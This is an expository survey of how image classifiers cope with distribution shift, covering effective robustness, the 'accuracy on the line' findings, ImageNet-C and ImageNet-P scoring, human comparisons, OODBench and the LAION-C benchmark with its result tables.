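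Effective robustness can rise even when a model becomes less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. For example, a training method might lower the 80% model's ordinary accuracy to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 68% to 55%. The line predicts 46% shifted accuracy for a model at 60%, so effective robustness is 9 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, which is −13 points here. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

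One test measures consistency between neighbouring video frames by scoring a model on the frame it handles worst. On this test, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so models without this training still performed better on it.

### Gains on distortions and gains on photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method intended to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's training set contains. The conditions covered seven natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs or video frames, and many synthetic ones, such as added noise and blur.

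Ordinary accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on the natural shifts. The fitted line explained almost 100% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. Models may still perform poorly on ObjectNet, even though their scores on it are predictable.

Gains on synthetic distortions mostly did not carry over to new photographs. Many of the special training methods raised effective robustness to noise, blur and similar changes. Across the nonstandard models, however, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to distortions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. A few individual distortions, such as changed brightness, were better predictors than the average over all distortions, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness to the new photographs.

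ImageNet-R is an exception. Models trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that artificially alter the training images, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was also positive. Methods based on synthetic changes can therefore help with natural shifts, but a method that works on distortions or paintings will not necessarily work on a particular kind of photograph.

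Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help consistently. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line for one group of new photographs, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. On ImageNetV2, the largest improvement reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. When Taori and colleagues trained on only part of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. More of the same kind of data seems to move models along the line, and whether they rise above it probably depends on what else the data contain.

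### How far the line extends

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the pattern across more than 3,000 models. They trained models on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras, and tested each on data from a different source or under different conditions. The table gives some of their results. R² is the share of variance that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

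| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |

Very different kinds of models fall on these lines. On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by comparing it with stored examples, followed the same line as neural networks. Stopping training early, using as little as 1% of the training images or changing a network's size changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the line. For these shifts, changes that raised ordinary accuracy also raised shifted accuracy by a predictable amount.

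The pattern did not hold for some other shifts. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Even a simple distortion can weaken the relationship. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44.

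They model both outcomes mathematically. In the model, two classes are round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ and pushes their centres in a random direction. A linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, depends on one direction in this space. In such a space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so the push affects every classifier very little. The probit of shifted accuracy is therefore α/γ times the probit of ordinary accuracy, which is a straight-line relationship. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier at 97.7% falls to about 92%, and one at 84% to about 76%.

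This result requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that harms some much more than others. Selecting photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, as in ImageNet-A, also makes the test depend on a model. Training a classifier on other data can break the independence in a way that helps the classifier, if those data contain information about the shift.

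The clouds of data points must also keep their shape. Pixels in real images vary together, so adding independent noise to each pixel changes the cloud's shape. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise that varied in the same way as CIFAR-10 images, the R² of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their explanation for noise, but they have no explanation that would let them predict which real shifts will produce a line.

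### When higher accuracy goes with worse performance

In Camelyon17, ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse, with models that have higher ordinary accuracy doing worse after a shift. In their experiments, the reversal required both memorised wrong labels and a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

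In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to classify MNIST digits as below 5 or not. They mislabelled some digits and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. Training continued until the networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models that did better on data like the training set also did better on the shifted set when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

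They repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the region of the world partly predicted the label. They corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. The relationship was again negative among networks that had memorised the training labels. It was positive when no labels were corrupted, and more weakly positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised all the labels.

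To memorise a wrong label, a model must use details that are irrelevant to the correct answer. These details stay within their usual range on ordinary test images and may do little damage there. A shift to a different kind of image can change many of them at once, and the small errors add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove, for linear classifiers under certain conditions, that the risk of error after a shift grows with the number of irrelevant features a model uses and how strongly it relies on them. More training data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels has more of them to memorise.

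The satellite experiment had extreme label noise, whereas ImageNet's organisers found very few wrong labels in their own check, so the experiment does not suggest that the ImageNetV2 line will reverse. The result is more relevant to large collections with automatically generated labels, especially if developers train models until they fit every label.

### Models with almost equal accuracy

Ho and colleagues tested 3,000 vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. They drew 1,000 designs from each of three families of different sizes and used eight shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They compared the models' ranking on each set with their ranking by ImageNet accuracy, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests minus the share ranked in opposite orders.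 Agreement was fairly low for most of the shifted sets. The designs with the best ImageNet accuracy for their size were generally not the best on shifted images.

This does not contradict Miller and colleagues, because the best and worst ImageNet accuracies within each family of new models differed by only 0.6 to 2.3 points. A line fitted to models with accuracies from 35% to 83% can be very precise and still not help rank models that differ by half a point. The designs in each family also took their weights from one large trained network, so they are not 1,000 independent training runs.

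In the smallest family, models whose ImageNet accuracies were within 1.1 points of one another differed by up to 9.8 points on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult pictures made with an image generator. A developer who picks the top model from a close group may therefore gain a fraction of a point on ordinary images but lose several on unusual ones. Models that represented each image patch with a longer list of numbers tended to do better on most of the shifted sets.

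### Newer models and OODBench

The original lines are based on scores from image classifiers built in 2021 or earlier, and Ho and colleagues' transformers are also specialised ImageNet models. None of these studies shows how the leading general-purpose models of 2026 would do on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Extrapolating the old lines to these newer models would be unsafe because their training data are so different. Miller and colleagues already found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scored slightly above the usual line on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images when used without further training. It is also hard to know whether a test image is new to a model trained on web-scale data.

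*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Companies rarely disclose these models' training data, so the researchers looked for images in which an object was likely to be poorly represented in that data. They took labelled photographs from four collections of everyday and street scenes, and used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched each of its labels. A model flagged an image-label pair if the score was very low or if a different label scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models went into the hard group, and pairs flagged by only one went into the easier group. People then checked samples of the results.

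The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a bicycle. Each image-question pair appears twice, once with the question in the negative, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on ordinary pairs, 73.4% on the easier group and 65.1% on the hard group. Most other models also scored 20 to 30 points lower on the hard pairs than on the ordinary ones.

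Accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor predictor of how the models ranked on hard pairs. InternVL2.5 had the third-highest score on ordinary pairs (91.7%) and the lowest on hard ones (58.5%). Qwen2.5-VL was seventh on ordinary pairs (90.4%) and first on hard ones (68.7%). Scores on ordinary pairs ranged over only about eight points, and ten models are too few to fit a reliable line, but these changes in rank are much larger than those on ImageNetV2.

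OODBench shares a weakness with ImageNet-A, because its images were selected for making models fail. Requiring two models to fail reduces the influence of either one, and replacing them with other scoring models changed the tested models' accuracy by no more than about two points. Still, selecting images this way makes a large drop in accuracy likely from the start. Many flagged objects are also incidental to the scene, so the test mixes objects that look unfamiliar with objects that are easy to overlook. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, Gemini's score on hard pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. All ten models are several generations behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the scores may already be out of date.

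### What a user can infer from accuracy

For models trained on similar data, a clear lead on ImageNet is good evidence of a lead on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Predicting a model's actual score also requires the line that relates accuracy on the original test to accuracy under the new conditions. This line differs from one shift to another, so someone has to collect labelled images under the new conditions and test several models on them to find it. Until then, nobody knows whether the new conditions resemble ImageNetV2, where models keep their order, or Camelyon17, where a classifier with 95% accuracy at other hospitals could score anywhere from 95% to 50%, which is chance, at a new one.

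## How distortion benchmarks work and why they go out of date

A distortion benchmark is made by using a computer to alter photographs that already have labels. This is faster than collecting labelled photographs for every condition a model might be used in, and it avoids the problem that new photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once. The labels stay valid, the benchmark's makers control what changes and by how much, and researchers can test a model on the same picture with and without the change. However, the list of alterations is short and public, so later models may have been trained on the same alterations or similar ones. If so, a good score no longer shows how well a model handles distortions that were absent from its training.

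### ImageNet-C and its rule about training

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 distortions to the ImageNet validation images. Each distortion has five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable, so every image has 75 altered versions.

| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
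| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the program varies the effect from one image to the next. Each foggy picture, for instance, has its own fog.

Developers may train a model on ImageNet and any other images. They may also crop and mirror the training images and add distortions that aren't in the test, such as uniform noise. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), prohibited training on the 15 test distortions. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state clearly if they have done it.

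The rule exists because the 15 distortions represent all the others a model might encounter. A developer who trains a model on them learns how well it handles those 15, but will probably overestimate how well it handles others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four extra distortions for adjusting a model: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from rain or mud on a lens) and changed colour saturation.

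### Mean corruption error and its relative version

Some distortions are much harder than others, so ImageNet-C's main score compares each model with AlexNet. Let E(*f*, *c*, *s*) be the share of images that model *f* mislabels under distortion *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error for one distortion is

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ E(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, *c*, *s*),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

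The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean images, E(*f*, clean):

Relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [E(*f*, *c*, *s*) − E(*f*, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, *c*, *s*) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

The relative mCE measures how much accuracy a model loses on distorted images compared with how much AlexNet loses. It is an average over the 15 distortions.

The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. In this invented example with a single distortion, the distorted error is the average over the five severities.

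| Model | Clean error | Distorted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| X | 20% | 50% | 50/88 = 57% | 30/44 = 68% |
| Y | 10% | 44% | 44/88 = 50% | 34/44 = 77% |

Y makes fewer mistakes on the distorted images, so it has the better corruption error. X has the better relative score because it loses 30 points to the distortion, while Y loses 34. Y is the better choice for someone who only cares about labeling distorted images with fewer mistakes. The relative score is useful for finding out whether a model has gained anything on distorted images beyond its general improvement.

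Relative mCE is an imperfect measure of robustness, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on clean and distorted images and so gets an excellent score of zero. Effective robustness avoids this problem by comparing a model with others of the same ordinary accuracy.

Both scores also weight the distortions unevenly. AlexNet's average error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so reducing a model's error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by about 1.1 points for impulse noise and 1.8 for brightness. The imbalance is larger in the relative score because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under changed brightness but by 49 under impulse noise. Reducing a model's error by one percentage point therefore lowers that score almost four times as much for brightness as for impulse noise.

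### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on undistorted images. These are some of their results, in per cent.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
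| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell by nearly a quarter, while relative mCE hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the improvement on distorted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

The scores can be converted back into ordinary error rates. AlexNet's average error rises from 43.5% on clean images to about 79% on distorted ones, an increase of about 35 percentage points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points. ResNet-50, the newer network, makes far fewer mistakes in both conditions, but distortion raises its error rate slightly more.

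The average combines large changes in both directions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 62% for brightness and 79% for fog, so it loses much less accuracy than AlexNet to either. It loses more than AlexNet to JPEG compression (132%) and elastic stretching (146%). "Negligible change" describes only the average, and would be a poor guide for someone whose images have all been heavily compressed.

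The larger ResNeXt and DenseNet designs did improve on AlexNet's relative score. But accuracy on clean images does not always predict accuracy on distorted ones. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images and fewer on distorted ones, as does ResNet-18 compared with VGG-19. ResNeXt-50 is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower.

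Trying to fix one weakness sometimes made others worse. Denoising every image before classification raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because this also removed fine detail from images without noise. A test with only noisy images could have shown an improvement. Adjusting local contrast and then fine-tuning the network on the adjusted images helped with nearly all the distortions and lowered mCE to 74.5%.

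### ImageNet-P

A model can also be unstable under changes too slight to count as damage. For a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, covering ten kinds of change. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it slowly tilts, brightens or changes size.

The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model's top label changes. If a sequence has 31 frames and the label changes three times, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. In most sequences, each frame is compared with the one before it, but noisy frames have no natural order, so they are compared with the clean original. When the picture changed size slightly at each step, ResNet-18's top label changed at 15.6% of the steps.

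Flip probability doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct, so a model that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score. It also measures something different from mCE. VGG-19 has a lower flip probability than ResNet-18 (67% against 73%, relative to AlexNet) but a worse mCE.

### People and networks on twelve distortions

ImageNet-C scores compare networks with one another but don't show how well people could do. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested people and three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) on the same altered images. They used twelve alterations, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and false colours, and collected 82,880 human responses in a laboratory.

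People cannot reasonably choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers grouped some of them into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. A network's score for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all dog breeds. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterned noise, then clicked on a category. The short display limits how far the brain can reprocess an image, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it only once.

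People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour images. People did slightly better on low contrast and on two alterations of the image's frequency content, and their advantage was larger for uniform noise, blur, rotation and several other changes. As the images got worse, the networks also increasingly favoured certain categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, whereas people still used all 16 categories about equally.

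The networks had never trained on these distortions, so Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but this skill mostly did not transfer to other distortions. A network trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

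Training on many kinds of image did not make two networks robust to a kind of noise they had not seen. Each network trained on eight kinds of image and reached high accuracy on all of them. The only kind left out was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other, so each trained on the noise the other lacked. On the missing noise they scored 11–14%, where chance is 6.25% and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

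These networks all had the same design and were trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, so the result does not rule out that more variety would be enough. It does show why the rule against training on the test distortions matters, because a network trained on them can score near the top of the scale and still fail almost completely on a distortion that looks nearly the same.

### Training methods that resemble the test

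A developer can follow the rule and still prepare a model for ImageNet-C, because many training methods alter the training images at random and some of those alterations resemble the benchmark's distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that some methods proposed for general robustness worked well only because of this resemblance, according to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025). The 2021 study also produced ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten new distortions. If a method has produced general robustness, its gains should appear on ImageNet-C-bar too.

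Distortions that affect a network similarly are hard to identify by eye. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike to people, but training on one did not improve performance on the other. Distortions that look different might still affect a network's representations in similar ways. Forbidding certain distortions in training therefore cannot guarantee that the permitted ones are unrelated to those in the test.

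Recent scores vary with the choice of distortions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. ImageNet-C, the original set, treats each photograph as flat, so ImageNet-3DCC uses 12 distortions based on the three-dimensional layout of a scene. In a real scene, fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a camera focused on one object blurs others according to their distance.

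The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and mCE on the three distorted sets, all in per cent.

| Network or training method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
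| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Label smoothing makes the training targets less certain, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. TrivialAugment, like AugMix, alters images at random. These four methods differ by only half a point in accuracy but by almost five points in mCE on ImageNet-C. TrivialAugment is the best of the four on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC. A developer who consulted only ImageNet-C would have picked it, but on the ten newer distortions in ImageNet-C-bar it ranks third, four points worse than Mixup, which ranks first.

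The same figures are evidence that some gains are more than preparation for the test. AugMix improves on ordinary training by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. ConvNeXt-base, a later convolutional design, is far ahead on all three sets. Over a wide range of accuracies, the more accurate networks in the table also handle all three lists of distortions better.

Yang and colleagues' method finds the filters in a network's first stage whose outputs change little when the image is distorted, replaces the other filters with rearranged copies of these, and then continues ordinary training. In the main comparison, it lowered mCE on ImageNet-C for all 11 networks and training methods. On ImageNet-C-bar, it lowered mCE for seven and raised it slightly for four, which suggests that gains are easier to get on familiar distortions than on new ones. When combined with AugMix, for example,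 it reduced mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but increased it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8% to 75.4%. It also lowered AugMix's ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Severity on a human scale

Another limitation of ImageNet-C is that its five severities are program settings, and the same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening a dark picture may make the object easier to see, while brightening a pale one washes it out.

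In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the settings with an estimate of how much visible information each image has lost. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares an altered image with its original, and defined the visual change as max(0, 1 − VIF), where 0 means no loss and 1 means no useful information is left. They then generated images with random settings to cover as much of this range as possible.

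To measure how much of the range ImageNet-C covers, they divided the range into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered between 33% and 59% of the steps for the nine of its distortions they examined. Almost all of its Gaussian noise images had a visual change above 0.5, so it contains hardly any mild Gaussian noise. Their own images covered 59% to 100% of the steps.

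ImageNet-C's five settings leave gaps in the range of noise they cover, and this affects how models compare. Two versions of a training method called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one did better across the full range. Another pair of models swapped rank when tested across that range. An average over five settings depends on which noise levels are chosen, and in these cases most of them were heavy noise.

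Shen and colleagues measured people on the same scale. They recruited 7,718 participants online and used the 200-millisecond display and 16 categories of the earlier laboratory study. They drew one curve for people and one for each model, showing accuracy as visual change increased from 0 to 1. The area under a curve is the average accuracy over the whole range. Their human-relative index is

1 − (area by which the human curve exceeds the model's) / (area under the human curve).

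A model that equals or exceeds people everywhere has an index of 1. For median blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 53.2% accuracy and never exceeded people, whose average works out at about 84%. Its index was therefore 53.2/84, or about 0.63.

None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the largest gaps were on blurred images. The best three did better than people on heavy Gaussian noise, once visual change passed 0.85. One of them was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, which led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time. A model can therefore top the older benchmark and still do worse than people on images that have lost less detail.

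People's accuracy was also nearly the same for four kinds of noise at equal visual change. The models were less consistent, and most came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. This agrees with the failure to transfer between similar-looking noises, though the difference was much smaller here.

The scale also has limits. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, so it cannot grade a rotation or a new viewpoint. Online participants view the images on different screens and from different distances, which is why the earlier study tested people in a laboratory. A finer scale tests a distortion more thoroughly, but developers can train for it just as they can for the original. When Shen and colleagues trained two networks on about 12,000 images from their new range, both improved on the distortions tested.

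Another approach is to train a program to place patches of noise or blur where a chosen network is most sensitive, as Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues did in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023). Ten leading methods mostly did worse on these images than on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, even though the overall change to the pixels was comparable or smaller. Such a test stays difficult, but it resembles an adversarial attack more than a sample of ordinary bad photographs.

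### Distortions already in web-scale data

ImageNet-C was designed for models trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many later models were trained on LAION, a family of datasets with hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. The web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related words, and easily found similar images for all four of the benchmark's groups of distortions.

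A high score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't establish whether a web-trained model has acquired a general ability to recognize distorted images or has learned each kind of distortion from examples. Li and colleagues cite two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023 and 2024) that found a similar overlap for benchmarks based on image style, whose supposedly unusual pictures have counterparts in LAION-400M.

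A model that labels blurred photographs correctly is robust to blur, even if it learned this from millions of blurred photographs in its training data, and a user with a shaky camera can rely on that. But its score is no longer good evidence of how it will handle distortions missing from the training data. ImageNet-C is still a reasonable test of networks trained only on ImageNet, such as those in the 2026 results.

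### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test web-trained models on distortions absent from their training data, which was the original purpose of distortion benchmarks. They reasoned that web training data probably includes every realistic distortion, so they invented artificial ones.

| Distortion | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching average colour replace its tiles |
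| Glitched | Blocks shift sideways and the colour channels separate |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured line segments replace the original detail |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes cover it |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it |
| Luminance checkerboard | The squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker |

The benchmark applies six distortions, at five levels each, to photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The photographs belong to 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, assembled from 285 ImageNet classes. The researchers removed photographs that contained objects from more than one class. With 273 photographs per class, the benchmark has about 131,000 images.

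They tested 58 vision models, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 images in a laboratory. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the 2018 study, and then had two seconds to click on a class.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and ViT-L is a transformer that was first trained as a CLIP model.

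| Observer | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
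| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

In 2018, people outperformed models on almost every distortion. Here, the best models roughly match the best people on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, and easily beat them on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

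Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the human figures come from about six people per distortion, and "best person" combines results from different people. The students also saw 300 images with the same distortion and could get used to it, which should have helped them. Most of the vision models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they had already been trained on this kind of photograph, even if the distortion was new. GPT-4o and Gemini were given written instructions instead. Their scores are no basis for estimating how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

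Some of the models' lead probably comes from the background. At the highest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object and shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that models then use whatever remains of the surroundings, such as the water around a boat. The water leads them to the right label, but it would not help them recognize a boat on a trailer.

They also suggest that some models cope well with hidden objects because they were trained to fill in masked parts of images, but the scores only partly support this. A large BEiT-v2, also trained this way, scored 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8% with geometric shapes. A large CLIP-based transformer scored 24.6% with stickers and 64.4% with geometric shapes. A model that does well with one of these distortions can therefore do poorly with the other, even though both hide most of the object.

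Models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can score very differently on LAION-C. Three medium-sized transformers with ImageNet accuracies of 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.6% scored 36.4%, 47.1% and 42.2% on LAION-C, respectively. Across a wider range of accuracies, the two measures do rise together, from a ResNet-50 with 81.2% on ImageNet and 19.9% on LAION-C to the EVA models with about 90% and 67%. Even ImageNet-C accuracy is an imperfect guide to LAION-C accuracy. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changed order from one benchmark to the other.

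### Are the new distortions really new?

The name LAION-C implies that its images are out-of-distribution for models trained on LAION. Li and colleagues relied on indirect evidence for this rather than comparing the images one by one with the contents of LAION. They used a distance between collections of images, a comparison of difficulty, and the word search that found look-alikes for ImageNet-C.

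The distance is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. The method summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its images' representations in one network. It then computes

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each representation were a single number with standard deviation σ, this would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². Collections with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would be 9 + 1 = 10 apart.

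With representations from a CLIP model, the FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole. LAION could still contain images like those in LAION-C, because FID compares the mean and spread of whole datasets, while a test image is familiar if even a small part of the training data resembles it. For example, suppose half of the images in a training set have the value 0 and half have the value 10, giving a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. A test set in which every image has the value 10 has an FID of 50 (25 from the difference in means and 25 from the difference in standard deviations), although half the training images are identical to it. A test set in which every image has the value 5 has an FID of only 25, although no training image is like it.

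Accuracy alone also cannot show whether a distortion is new to a model. On versions of the two benchmarks with the same 16 classes, web-trained models did well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to the models. But an image with a familiar distortion can still be hard if too little of the object is left, and an image with a new distortion can be easy. The strongest models label over 97% of the checkerboard images correctly, either because they were trained on similar patterns or because they generalised to them.

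The comparison is also partly circular. Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that current models handled well. They set the distortion levels so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would perform at chance at the highest level. A benchmark made this way will be difficult whether or not its distortions are new. ImageNet-A has the same problem.

Some of the distortions clearly resemble images already online, such as photo mosaics and glitch art, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a publicly available program. They claim only that such images are rare in web-scale data, which is plausible. A more direct test would be to search the training set for images whose representations are close to that of each LAION-C image, remove them, retrain the model and measure how much its score falls. This is expensive for web-scale models, and outsiders can't do it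 when a company keeps its training data private.

### How quickly a model can learn the new test

Very low scores might mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to name the object. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. None of these images were in the test set.

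| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
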